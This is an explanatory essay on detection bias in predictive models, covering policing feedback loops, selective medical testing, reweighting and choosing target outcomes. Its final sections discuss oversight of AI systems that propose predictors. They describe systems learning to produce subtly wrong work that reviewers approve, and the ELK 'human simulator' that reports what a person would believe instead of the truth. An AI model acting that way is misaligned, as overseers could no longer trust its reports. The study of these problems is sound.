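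Suppose both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate. The share of red balls eventually settles at a random level, so the police would never learn that the rates are equal. The likelihood of each level depends on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. If it held one of each, every final share between 0% and 100% is equally likely.

If the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B, the share of visits to B approaches 100%. Each visit to B is slightly more likely than a visit to A to add a ball, and each ball added this way makes another visit to B more likely.

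Reported incidents weaken the loop because they enter the data wherever the officer goes. Ensign and colleagues show that A's long-run share of visits is then

x = (1 + κ)/2 − √{[(1 + κ)/2]² − κs},

where s is A's true share of crime and κ is the weighted total of reported incidents divided by the weighted difference in discovered incidents. With equal weights and crime rates of 10% and 11%, κ is 0.21 / 0.01 = 21 and s is 47.6%. The formula gives x = 46.4%, which is a minor error. In the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents, the busier one would receive about 60% of visits when its true share is 57%, compared with 100% if the police used only discovered incidents. Reports therefore remove most of the problem in this model, provided that residents of both areas report the same share of crimes.

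The correction gives less weight to discovered incidents from places that officers visit often. Suppose neighbourhoods A and B both have a crime rate of 10%, and an officer spends 900 of 1,000 days in A.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Days visited | 900 | 100 |
| Incidents discovered | 90 | 10 |
| Share of incidents discarded | 90% | 10% |
| Incidents kept | 9 | 9 |

The police discard each discovered incident with a probability equal to that neighbourhood's share of visits, and keep all reported incidents. This resembles weighting survey strata, where each person counts in inverse proportion to their chance of selection. Ensign and colleagues also applied the correction to PredPol's inputs without changing the algorithm. In 300 simulated years, the predictions remained noisy but varied around the correct shares.

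Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may fail if discovered and reported incidents do not follow true crime rates. The correction also requires every area to have some chance of a visit. Their simulated officer chose areas at random, with probability proportional to predicted crime. Real departments often send officers only to the highest-ranked areas, and an area that never ranks high enough to be visited has no discovered incidents to reweight.

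### Evidence from real patrols

The main reply from PredPol's side is that most such systems use crimes reported by the public, such as burglary and car theft. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) make this argument in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* Brantingham and Mohler co-founded the company. The paper tests for bias with data from a trial in three Los Angeles police divisions, in which officers received a map each day from either the algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random.

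The ethnic mix of arrests did not differ significantly between days when officers used the algorithm's boxes and days when they used the analysts'. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's boxes, but those boxes also had more reported crime. The number of arrests per reported crime was similar in two divisions and lower in the third.

This is good evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more unequal than the analysts did, but a bias common to both would not show up. The trial also alternated between the two maps from day to day, so a feedback loop had little chance to develop separately under either.

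Data on reported crime also miss some crimes, because not every victim goes to the police. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues that used only crimes reported by victims. The models predicted too few hotspots in districts where victims seldom go to the police, regardless of the true crime rate. *Likelihood-Free Estimation for Spatiotemporal Hawkes processes with missing data* (2025) explains that Akpinar and colleagues could simulate this because the city's Chamber of Commerce regularly surveys residents about whether they report crimes.

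In their own simulation of Baltimore, Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol's method with ordinary hot-spot maps, which mark where recorded crime is densest. Both produced feedback loops. Over 300 days, PredPol's method was generally fairer and more accurate. The researchers conclude that its bias grew faster, although on one measure the maps based on the previous month's crime changed fastest. In some runs the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods. The simulation treats Baltimore's crime records as complete and accurate and gives every crime the same 40% chance of being reported, so it leaves out the unequal reporting that mattered in Bogotá.

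*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) provides the most direct evidence of how patrols affect the data. It studies a US jurisdiction of more than a million people, where the list of crimes used to generate PredPol boxes changed in November 2019. The software kept calculating the old boxes but stopped sending them to officers, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers saw with similar ones they didn't see.

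| Recorded incidents, per 1,000 boxes in a shift | Average | Effect of sending the box to officers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious property and violent crime | 9.3 | About 3 fewer |
| Calls about gunshots | 0.49 | About 0.5 more |

Traffic incidents also rose, but the increase was only marginally significant. The direction of the loop therefore seems to depend on the type of crime. Patrols that deter burglary reduce the number of records, so a dangerous box may look safe because officers have been there. Patrols that lead to more gunshot calls add records, so they may make a box look more dangerous, and these calls were among the software's inputs. Jabri had no data on where officers actually went, so the figures describe the effect of listing a box, not of a given amount of patrol time.

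The Markup's *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021) analysed more than 5.9 million real PredPol predictions and found persistent differences in residents' race and income between the areas the software targeted and those it did not. The predictions cannot show how much of this pattern reflects actual crime.

Sending some patrols to random boxes would provide independent data, but slowly, because even PredPol's highest-risk boxes had only about 9 serious crimes per 1,000 shifts. Ratcliffe (2020) found that small areas made it hard to achieve statistical power in a trial in Philadelphia. Surveying residents of whole districts about crimes against them is more practical, though it does not cover offences without a direct victim, such as drug possession.

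### Using chance differences in testing

When nobody can test people at random, chance may still have influenced who was tested. Mullainathan and Obermeyer used this idea in a study of heart attacks covering 246,265 emergency visits to one hospital. Doctors ordered a stress test or cardiac catheterisation after 2.9% of visits. A model trained on those test results predicted which patients had a blocked artery.

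Applying that model directly to untested patients gave an implausibly high estimate. In the held-out data, doctors' tests had produced 266 positive results. The model predicted that testing its high-risk untested patients would produce 2,738. Doctors had used information that the model lacked, including ECGs. When Mullainathan and Obermeyer added ECGs for patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for every one of the highest-risk untested patients.

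They therefore looked at what happened to untested patients over the next 30 days. About 1.1% died or had another major cardiac event, compared with 15.6% in the model's highest-risk group. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when this risk reaches 2%. The model overestimated how many of these patients had blockages, but it still found a group at high risk.

This substitute is valid only if later events reflect blockages that doctors missed. The hospital learned of non-fatal events only if patients returned to the same health system, while national records provided the deaths. Doctors might also have left some patients untested because they were too frail for treatment. To check this, Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked at patients who had not had an ECG, a cheap test that doctors order at the slightest suspicion of heart trouble. In the highest-risk group of these patients, 4.3%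 had a cardiac event.

The study's other substitute uses differences between emergency shifts. Some triage teams, the staff who first assess patients, prompt more heart testing than others. A patient's team depends largely on when they arrive, so the researchers compared shifts while adjusting for the hour, day, week and year. Arriving during a higher-testing shift had no significant effect on patients' health overall. Among the highest-risk patients, arriving during the highest-testing shifts lowered the death rate over the following year by about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly a third.

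This comparison is valid only if patients are similar across shifts and the triage team affects their long-term health only through testing. Age, sex, income and known risk factors did not differ significantly between shifts, which supports the first assumption. The assumption about the triage team is more doubtful. In one example, a high-risk patient's chance of a test was 19.9% on the highest-testing shifts and 16.8% on the lowest. If the deaths came from a similar comparison, nearly every extra test would have prevented a death, which is implausible. Teams that test more may also provide better care in other ways, or chance may have enlarged the estimate. Mullainathan and Obermeyer point out that better care in general should have helped lower-risk patients too, but sicker patients may benefit most from it.

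A reviewer can use shifts to judge a single predictor. Suppose two shifts each see 10,000 similar patients who have the predictor. One shift tests 300 of them and finds 45 blockages, and the other tests 400 and finds 50. The first 300 tests had a yield of 15%, but the extra 100 found only 5 blockages, a yield of 5%. If extra tests on patients without the predictor also have a yield of 5%, the predictor does not help identify blockages among patients doctors are unsure about. This calculation assumes that the second shift would test everyone the first would, plus some others. It does not cover patients whom no shift would test.

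### Random audits and blood surveys

Tax authorities face the same problem as hospitals, because ordinary audits target returns that already look suspicious. The US Internal Revenue Service therefore also audits a random sample of returns, and uses the results to estimate evasion and to improve how it selects returns for ordinary audits. Using the random sample to judge predictors assumes that auditors detect evasion equally well in every kind of return. They probably find false deductions more easily than money in offshore accounts, so a real predictor of offshore evasion could look useless in the random sample.

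A serosurvey tests blood from a random sample of the population for antibodies, which can reveal undiagnosed infections. It assumes that nearly everyone who was infected develops antibodies, that the antibodies last until the survey, and that willingness to take part is unrelated to past infection. Using leftover blood from hospital laboratories is cheaper, but those people had a blood test for a reason, so the sample is again not random.

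Japan's airport tests also did not depend on whom doctors suspected of being infected, but the results for single countries varied widely. Liu and colleagues estimated that infections were about 26 times as common as official counts implied in Nepal, more than 30 times in India and 177 times in Pakistan. Some of this variation may be due to differences in who travelled to Japan.

### Costs and objections

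The test may be too dangerous or expensive to give to people at random. Catheterisation can damage an artery, harm the kidneys or cause a stroke. At $20,000 each, 2,280 procedures would cost about $46 million, and most participants would have nothing to gain. A researcher could use a safer test, or randomise only patients for whom doctors consider testing and not testing equally reasonable. The second option gives an answer only for those patients.

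Random checks outside medicine also impose burdens on people who have done nothing wrong. An audit can take a taxpayer many hours, and a random patrol can lead to unnecessary stops. Compensating people and using the smallest adequate sample reduce the burden. Making participation voluntary does too, but it brings back the problem of refusals.

Another harm is overdiagnosis, which means finding a disease that would never have caused trouble. If 29% of men in their sixties have unnoticed prostate cancer, as the autopsy figure used by Sharvit and Mandel suggests, thorough testing of 1,140 such men would find about 330 cancers. Many of these men would never have had symptoms, but some would be treated, which can cause incontinence or impotence.

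Overdiagnosis also makes the sample less informative. A predictor may be associated with harmless tumours but not with dangerous ones, or the reverse. Recording each case's severity helps, but dangerous cases are rarer, so studying them requires a larger sample.

Tests also make mistakes, even when everyone has the same one. Suppose a test finds 90% of cases and wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. True risks of 4% and 2% would appear as 4.6% and 2.8%, so the ratio would fall from 2 to about 1.6 and the researcher would need about 1,750 people per group instead of 1,140. If the error rates are known, the true risk is

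(share who test positive − false-positive rate) / (share of cases found − false-positive rate).

The correction is less reliable when the condition is rare. If 1% of people have it, the same test gives 90 true positives and 99 false positives in every 10,000 people, so a small error in the assumed false-positive rate greatly changes the corrected result.

If the test's error rates differ between people with and without the predictor, the sample has the same kind of bias as the records. The researcher can check this in both groups by giving a more accurate test to everyone who tests positive and to a random selection of those who test negative.

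## Choosing whether to keep, adjust or drop a predictor, or change the target

Whether to keep a predictor depends on what the model is for. A stroke unit planning its staffing can use colonoscopy codes if they improve the forecast, but a programme looking for undiagnosed strokes should not, because the codes point to people who already see doctors often.

Using a model to direct inspections is similar to using one to find undiagnosed strokes. *A Nonparametric Bayesian Model to Adjust for Monitoring Bias* (Auerbach, Crimmins and colleagues, 2025) notes that many cities use residents' complaints to decide where to fill potholes and remove fallen trees. Neighbourhoods that complain promptly then appear to need more repairs. A model that ranks streets by expected complaints may forecast next month's complaints well and still send crews to the wrong streets. Using predictors to suggest causes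 is the most demanding use, because even a predictor with a real link to the target may not cause it.

If a predictor is unsuitable for the intended use, the reviewer can drop it, correct for how the data were collected, or choose a different outcome for the model to predict.

### Dropping the predictor

Giving a model every available predictor, as developers often do, can make it worse at predicting the target if it is trained on a record instead of the target itself. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proves that dropping a doubtful predictor improves such a model's predictions of the target if, among people who are alike on all the other predictors, those with the doubtful one have more records but the same amount of the target or less. The proof measures accuracy by mean squared error and assumes that the predictor has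 a linear effect on the prediction.

Groups A and B from the first example fit the rule. Both have a true risk of 2%, but doctors find 80% of cases in A and 40% in B. A model that uses group membership predicts 1.6% for A and 0.8% for B, and its root-mean-square error is 0.89 percentage points. Without group membership, it predicts 1.2% for everyone and the error falls to 0.80. If A's true risk were 3%, keeping group membership would reduce the error from 1.03 to 0.95, although the model would exaggerate the difference between the groups.

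Zanger-Tishler and colleagues mainly discuss arrests as a stand-in for crime. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because police there make arrests for a larger share of offences. A model trained on arrests correctly predicts more future arrests for this person, but it would be wrong to read that as a prediction of more future crime.

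They tested the idea on 25,918 felony arrests in a US county. The data did not include undetected crimes, so they simulated reoffending under different assumptions. Leaving out the area gave better predictions of crime if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others with the same age and arrest record, but including it was better if those people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. Arrest data cannot show which assumption is right.

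The most common problem with dropping a predictor is that others carry the same information. In the earlier calculation with colonoscopy, injury, breast lump and sinusitis codes, people with all four had 1.38 times the recorded risk of people with none. Without colonoscopy, people with all three remaining codes still had 1.34 times the recorded risk of people with none of them. The reviewer would have to drop the whole group to remove that information, and a model with thousands of codes may contain hundreds of weaker substitutes.

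An alternative is to train the model with the doubtful predictor, then set that predictor to the same value for every case when making predictions. Ecologists do this when sightings cluster near roads, by predicting as if every place were the same distance from a road. Keeping the predictor in training makes the other predictors less likely to act as substitutes for it. But if the predictor also affects the true risk, this method removes the real effect along with the false one.

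A predictor that reflects unequal data quality can also improve how the model uses other predictors. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* examines a risk score in a setting where under-reporting of family history differed by race. Without race, the score underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race raised their share of the higher-risk half of participants from 66.1% to 74.4%.

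For example, suppose 20% of people in each of two equal-sized groups have a family history, which raises their risk from 2% to 4%. The records include 90% of these histories in the first group and 30% in the second. People with no recorded history then have an average risk of 2.05% in the first group and 2.30% in the second, but a model that doesn't include group membership predicts 2.18% for both. Keeping group membership as a predictor corrects this error. But if doctors also missed more cases of the disease in the second group, the same predictor would lower that group's predicted risk, as it does for group B.

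### Adjusting for visits and tests

Comparing people who have had the same number of visits or tests should remove differences that arise only because some people see doctors more often. *Leveraging health records to identify diagnoses associated with recurrent pregnancy loss* tried this at two Californian medical centres. At Stanford, patients with recurrent pregnancy loss had a median of 31 visits, compared with 14 for other patients, and adjusting for visits weakened many of the associations with other diagnoses. At the University of California, San Francisco, the medians were 42.5 and 41, and the adjustment made little difference.

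The researchers nevertheless reported the unadjusted figures as their main results, because visits can be a cause or a consequence of a diagnosis. If a disease brings people to the doctor, adjusting for visits can hide a real association. For example, people with severe heart disease have more visits and more strokes. A model that includes the number of visits may use it as a measure of severity, so it may give heart disease too little weight.

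Sickness and readiness to seek care both increase the number of visits, so the number of visits is a collider, and adjusting for it can create a false association between them. Suppose 5,000 people seek care readily and 5,000 avoid it. In each group, 10% have a disease, and the records include every case. Among those who seek care readily, 90% of sick people and 50% of healthy people have many visits. Among those who avoid it, 60% of sick people and 10% of healthy people do.

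| | Seek care readily | Avoid care | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 500 of 5,000 sick (10%) | 500 of 5,000 sick (10%) | 1.0 |
| People with many visits | 450 of 2,700 sick (16.7%) | 300 of 750 sick (40%) | 0.42 |
| People with few visits | 50 of 2,300 sick (2.2%) | 200 of 4,250 sick (4.7%) | 0.46 |

After adjustment, seeking care appears to halve the risk, and so a colonoscopy code would appear to protect people from the disease.

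A reviewer can reduce the problem by counting only visits from before the disease could have begun, or only routine visits such as check-ups. The reviewer can also compare the result with data that do not depend on visits, such as the health surveys used in *Addressing Information Biases Within Electronic Health Record Data*.

### Weighting by the chance of detection

If the detection probability p is known, each recorded case can count as 1/p cases. Each recorded case then counts as 1.25 in group A and 2.5 in group B, which gives the correct total of 200 in each group.

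Survey researchers use the same method with the chance of selection, which they know because they set it. *Survey-aware Machine Learning* (Oh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a US health survey that deliberately includes extra older people. A diabetes model had an AUROC of 0.782 in the people surveyed, but 0.809 after weighting them to represent the whole population. Training the model with weights as well gave 0.830, although the confidence intervals overlapped. With hospital records, someone has to estimate p, and any error carries over into the weights.

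Small probabilities make the result unstable. Suppose a group has 200 true cases and doctors have a 1% chance of finding each one. On average they find two, each of which counts as 100. But 13% of the time they find none, and the estimated total is zero. Analysts often limit the largest weights. Oh and colleagues describe this as accepting a small bias to get more stable estimates. Here the bias would be large, because a limit of 20 would reduce the average estimate from 200 cases to 40.

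As with selective labels, weighting fails if doctors never examine a group, because there are no recorded cases to weight. The reviewer can either exclude the group from any claim about the model or obtain an independent sample of outcomes that includes it.

### Marking missing values

A missingness indicator is an extra predictor that records whether a value is missing. It lets the model use informative presence explicitly, without a substitute value that looks like a real result.

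An indicator works only while people keep collecting data in the same way. Suppose doctors test 200 of 1,000 patients, of whom 42 have a disease, and 8 of the other 800 patients also have it. A model that uses only an indicator of whether each patient was tested predicts a risk of 21% for tested patients and 1% for the rest. If the hospital then starts testing everyone, the model predicts 210 cases among the next 1,000 patients, when there are still only 50. A developer who keeps an indicator should plot the share of missing values each month and retrain the model after any sudden change.

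### Modelling how people detect the event

Another approach is to estimate the target and the collection process together. Auerbach and colleagues did this for lilacs in the north-eastern United States. Volunteers visit the plants repeatedly and report whether the flowers are open. Researchers want the peak bloom date, when half of the lilacs at a site have bloomed, but often use the date of the first report of open flowers instead.

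That date can be too late or too early. If all the lilacs at a site bloomed on the same day, someone who visited once a week would report the bloom 3.5 days late on average. But lilacs bloom at different times and volunteers make mistakes, so frequent visits give more chances for an unusually early report.

Auerbach and colleagues compared this shortcut with two corrections in two simulations. One correction assumes that bloom dates follow a bell curve, and the other fits a flexible curve whose only restriction is that the share of plants in bloom never falls. The dates followed a bell curve in one simulation and fell into three clusters in the other, as they might if some plants grew in sun, some in partial shade and some in full shade.

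| True pattern of bloom dates | Visits | Average error of first report | Average error of bell curve | Average error of flexible curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 40 | 41.4 days | 1.2 days | 6.3 days |
| Bell curve | 60 | 49.9 days | 0.5 days | 3.6 days |
| Three clusters | 40 | 21.9 days | 25.7 days | 4.7 days |
| Three clusters | 60 | 30.1 days | 25.7 days | 3.3 days |

With three clusters and 40 visits, the bell-curve correction was worse than no correction. It was slightly better with 50 or 60 visits, but only because the shortcut had become less accurate. More visits didn't improve the bell-curve correction because the curve's shape was wrong. Half the plants had bloomed by about day 65, but the late cluster pulled the centre of the symmetrical curve to about day 90.

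The flexible curve avoids most of this error, but its estimates vary more at random. When the dates followed a bell curve, its typical error at a single site with 40 visits was 22 days, twice that of the bell-curve correction. When the dates formed three clusters, the error was 28 days, barely less than the shortcut's 30. The flexible curve's advantage is therefore clearest when researchers average many sites.

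At 25 real sites in 2022, the flexible method put peak bloom an average of 48 days later than the shortcut did. Most of the corrected dates fell between late April and early June, which matches historical records. This match is important evidence because the method's assumptions could fail. It assumes that volunteers are right on average, which would be false if they regularly mistook buds for flowers. It also assumes that each report is independent of the last, which would be false if volunteers were influenced by remembering last week's report.

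Fajardo-Fontiveros, Mattei and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning mathematical models for incidence estimation during pandemics*, used a model of detection to estimate Covid-19 infections from cases and tests. Their starting point is

new infections = reported cases × Tⁿ,

where T is the share of the population tested that day and n is zero or negative. If T is 1% and n is −0.5, each reported case stands for 10 infections, so 500 cases mean 5,000 infections. If n is −0.6, each case stands for about 16, and the estimate rises to 7,900.

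Earlier researchers had treated n as constant within each country. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues found that it varied considerably over time, so they let it depend on both tests and reported cases. They used a program to search for the simplest formula that fitted four months of data from nine countries, then tested the results on the next two months. One formula, with different constants for each country, predicted infections better than separate formulas did.

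The researchers trained and tested the formulas using estimates of the true number of infections, which they reconstructed from deaths by assuming that a constant share of infected people died. If better treatment had lowered that share by a quarter during the test months, the predictions would have been compared with infection numbers that were a quarter too low. The method found the correct formula in all 16 simulated epidemics, but each simulation used a formula the program could find. Unlike the lilac simulations, these simulations do not show what happens when the model of detection is wrong.

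### Predicting health instead of cost

Sometimes it is better to change the outcome the model predicts. The best-known example comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in their course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. US hospitals used the algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to people with complex health needs. It used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's next-year medical costs, which hospitals treated as a measure of need. By industry estimates, tools of this kind assess about 200 million people a year.

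Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the algorithm's scores, its inputs and the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. They compared the health of patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, above which patients automatically qualified for the programme, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes at the same score.

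The algorithm predicted costs well for both groups. At the median score, costs in the following year were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that barriers to care, discrimination and lower trust in doctors all contribute. Cost therefore resembles a record with unequal detection, because it depends on both need and how much of that need is treated. Excluding race from the algorithm's inputs did not prevent the bias, because the bias was in the outcome it predicted.

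They then trained three new models on the same inputs, changing only the outcome. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
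| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost captured about 40% more of the conditions and about a quarter less of the cost. The study's most quoted result, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5% in the share of Black patients who automatically qualified, is larger but comes from a simulation. The simulation swapped healthier White patients for sicker Black patients using the conditions they actually had, which a real model would have to predict. The 26.7% is therefore probably a better guide to what predicting a new outcome can achieve.

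The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with Obermeyer and colleagues to try an outcome that combined health and cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Later studies have looked for easier ways to get similar improvements. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues kept cost as the outcome but removed past costs and demographic information, reducing the predictors from 150 to 128. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients with at least three chronic conditions and more Black patients. They used an artificial version of Obermeyer and colleagues' data, released to protect patients' privacy, so the size of the improvement may differ in real records. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial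 Biases* reports a method that could identify the least biased of the three outcomes from only 1,024 patients.

These studies all rely on diagnosed chronic conditions. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* warns that if doctors miss more disease in minority groups, estimates based on diagnoses will understate the disparities. Predicting diagnoses is better than predicting cost, but it does not remove detection bias.

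### When accurate records answer the wrong question

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that better outcome labels can fix biases of this kind. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, argues that better labels are often not enough. Target specification bias is a mismatch between the outcome decision-makers have in mind and the outcome the data represent, and it can exist even if every record is correct.

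Tal's main example is a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could decide whom to admit to hospital. One model learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death. Doctors often sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and this treatment saved lives. There is no reason to think the deaths were miscounted, but a hospital that followed the model would have given these patients lower priority.

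Suppose that with ordinary care 15% of patients with asthma and 10% of other patients would die, and that intensive care lowers the death rate for patients with asthma to 5%. The risk ratio in the records is then 0.5, but it would be 1.5 if both groups received ordinary care. Collecting more data would only make the estimate of 0.5 more precise. In a summary of the paper, Tal adds that the bias tends to become more pronounced as data improve, because it comes from a real effect of treatment rather than from errors.

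Diagnoses raise the same issue. A doctor deciding whom to refer wants to know what a prompt, accurate test would show if everyone with the same symptoms had one. An independent outcome sample can come close to answering this. But in the asthma example, the equivalent would be treating everyone equally, which would mean withholding care from people who need it. Researchers would have to estimate the effect of treatment instead, and their estimate could be wrong in the same way as a model of detection.

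Tal compares this problem to measuring time. The second is defined by a caesium atom free from all outside disturbance, which no laboratory can produce. Physicists estimate how far each atomic clock departs from this ideal and include the uncertainty in its stated accuracy. Tal proposes that developers likewise report a medical model's accuracy relative to the outcome its users want to know, not just its agreement with the records.

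The argument does not apply to a hospital that wants to forecast deaths under its current practices, which should use the ratio of 0.5. A reviewer can distinguish this use from others by asking users to define the target in one sentence that includes the tests and treatment everyone would receive.

### Decisions for three stroke predictors

The table shows these choices for prior stroke, colonoscopy and sinusitis, assuming the checks supported the likely explanations: prior stroke is a real predictor inflated by miscoded follow-up visits, colonoscopy mainly reflects use of care, and some recent sinusitis codes record early strokes that a doctor mistook for sinus headaches.

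To find missed strokes, researchers have to change the outcome before they decide on predictors, because a model trained on stroke codes learns only from strokes that someone recognised. A suitable outcome would be the result of a brain scan in an independent sample.

| Use | Prior stroke | Colonoscopy | Sinusitis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting a stroke unit's workload | Keep, and count follow-up visits if they need staff | Keep, and retrain if screening rules change | Keep if it improves the forecast |
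| Finding missed strokes | Keep if it predicts new strokes on the scans | Drop, along with other signs of frequent care | Keep codes from the past few weeks if they predict strokes on the scans, and drop older ones |
| Suggesting causes of stroke | Use as a sign of underlying disease, and look for what caused the earlier stroke | Drop, unless strokes rise soon after the procedure among people who stopped blood thinners | Drop, unless the link is stronger for infections confirmed by a scan |

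## What an overseer needs when an AI system proposes the predictors

The decisions about prior stroke, colonoscopy and sinusitis assume that a person designed the checks and saw all the results. AI systems built on language models can now search a dataset, choose predictors, test them and write the justification with little human help. The overseer, the person or body that must accept or reject the recommendation, may see only the final report.

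### Why a good score and a good explanation are not enough

Suppose a hospital asks an AI system for predictors of stroke and scores its choices by how well they predict stroke codes. A predictor that doubles the chance that a stroke is detected earns the same score as an equally common one that doubles the true risk, because both double the recorded risk. The system learns to predict the codes, which are a proxy objective for the strokes the hospital wants to know about.

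Searching more predictors makes the problem worse. Suppose true risk ratios and detection ratios vary independently across the candidates, with 95% of each between about 0.55 and 1.8. Each candidate's recorded ratio is its true risk ratio multiplied by its detection ratio, and the system picks the candidate with the highest recorded ratio.

| Candidates searched | Typical recorded ratio of the winner | Part due to true risk | Part due to detection |
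|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The wider search finds a better predictor but also overstates its strength more. If detection varied more than true risk, most of the selected predictor's apparent strength would come from differences in detection.

A written explanation doesn't solve this, because a language model can invent a plausible link between sinusitis and stroke as easily as people can. Citations may add little, because many of the cited studies used the same kind of hospital records.

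All of this can happen without any intention to deceive. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) makes a similar argument about AI safety research. Training on human approval rewards work that looks right, so the remaining errors are mostly ones that reviewers seldom catch.

For example, a system might submit 100 unsound predictors, 50 obviously wrong and 50 subtly wrong. If reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones, they approve 45, and 40 of these are subtly wrong. If the system then learns to produce more predictors like the approved ones, the same reviewers will catch only 28% of its errors, compared with 55% at the start.

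Bowkis and colleagues also warn that AI systems with shared training make correlated mistakes, so approval from five copies of one model is worth much less than five independent opinions. They note that science usually corrects its errors through repeated testing. But with detection bias, repeating the tests on new records would only confirm the error.

### Reporting the truth or what a person would conclude

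AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, have studied a closely related problem. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose plans whose predicted images look good. But some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and their images would look just as good.

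| Guarding the diamond | Predicting strokes |
|---|---|
| Whether the diamond is still there | Whether a person has had a stroke |
| What the camera shows | Whether the records contain a stroke code |
| Tampering that makes the image misleading | Uneven detection |
| What a person watching the video would conclude | What a reviewer would conclude about a predictor |

People could train the system to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", but they can supply correct answers only in cases they understand. Christiano and colleagues describe two ways a system could learn to match those answers. A "direct translator" reports what the system has inferred about the world, while a "human simulator" reports what a person would believe after seeing the same video. If people answer every training question correctly, both get a perfect score, so the training gives no reason to expect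 one over the other.

Mistakes in the training answers favour the human simulator. Suppose reviewers label 100 predictors as real or as products of detection, and wrongly call five detection predictors real because each has a plausible mechanism. A system that reports the truth agrees with 95 labels, while one that imitates the reviewers can agree with all 100. Only mistakes that follow a pattern have this effect, since no system can predict random ones.

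Asking for more varied answers doesn't fix this either. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward systems whose answers are harder to predict. A system could earn that reward by choosing at random among the stories that a person would find consistent with the observations. A hospital might then receive a different detailed but uninformative explanation for each predictor.

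Weak-to-strong training raises the same question about mistakes in labels. Researchers train a strong model on labels from a weaker one, hoping that it will become more accurate than its supervisor. Burns and colleagues proposed this in 2023 as a model of how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves. Their main measure is

performance gap recovered = (S − W) / (C − W),

where W is the weak model's accuracy, S is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak labels, and C is its accuracy after training on correct labels. With values of 60%, 75% and 80%, the strong model recovers 75% of the gap.

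Diagnosis codes are weak labels in this sense. If doctors miss more cases in group B than in group A, group membership predicts the errors, and a more capable model may learn those errors more accurately. Calculating the performance gap recovered also requires correct labels for testing, which the hospital doesn't have.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) applies the camera comparison to language models, describing a model's "camera" as the whole procedure that turns events in the world into training text. A user can ask what is likely to follow a document that reports a stroke, but not directly what follows a stroke. A language model's medical knowledge may therefore share the bias in the records, because people write mostly about diagnosed cases.

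### Where the comparison breaks down

The diamond example assumes that the system internally represents what happened, since it could hardly predict a faked image without representing the tampering. A model trained on stroke codes only needs the product q × p, so it may never separate true risk from detection. In that case, there is no hidden knowledge to extract, even from an honest system. A language model might flag a possible detection effect based on text about screening, but estimating the size of that effect would still require information from outside the records.

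The guard also chooses actions that can change what the camera shows. A system that only recommends predictors doesn't change who receives a diagnosis, unless people use its predictions to decide whom to test, as in predictive policing.

Outcomes are also easier to check in medicine than in the setting Christiano and colleagues consider. They want a method that works even when a system can fool any number of cameras. Scanning the brains of a random sample of patients is expensive, but no one is arranging the patients' strokes to fool the scanner.

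Optimising a proxy doesn't always cause harm. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by Neth, gives an example with two good things, x and y, whose total value is x + y. Resources limit 2ˣ + 2ʸ to at most 20, and neither x nor y can be negative. Maximising x alone gives a total of about 4.25, which is a loss for someone who starts with 3 of each but a small gain for someone who starts with 2 of each. Similarly, screening guided by diagnosis codes could be worse than a good existing programme but still better than screening people at random.

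### Whether AI systems notice selection and data problems

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether AI systems recognise when a predictor they recommend reflects uneven detection. The closest evidence comes from tests with selected data, planted defects and leaked answers.

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 30 language models to design drones that would survive missions. The models could see damage only on drones that came back. In one family of scenarios, a working antenna reveals a drone's position to the enemy, so most survivors have damaged antennas. Strengthening the antenna makes the drone easier to find, even though it seems sensible. Each model could experiment with 200 drones in up to ten batches before submitting a design for 1,000 more.

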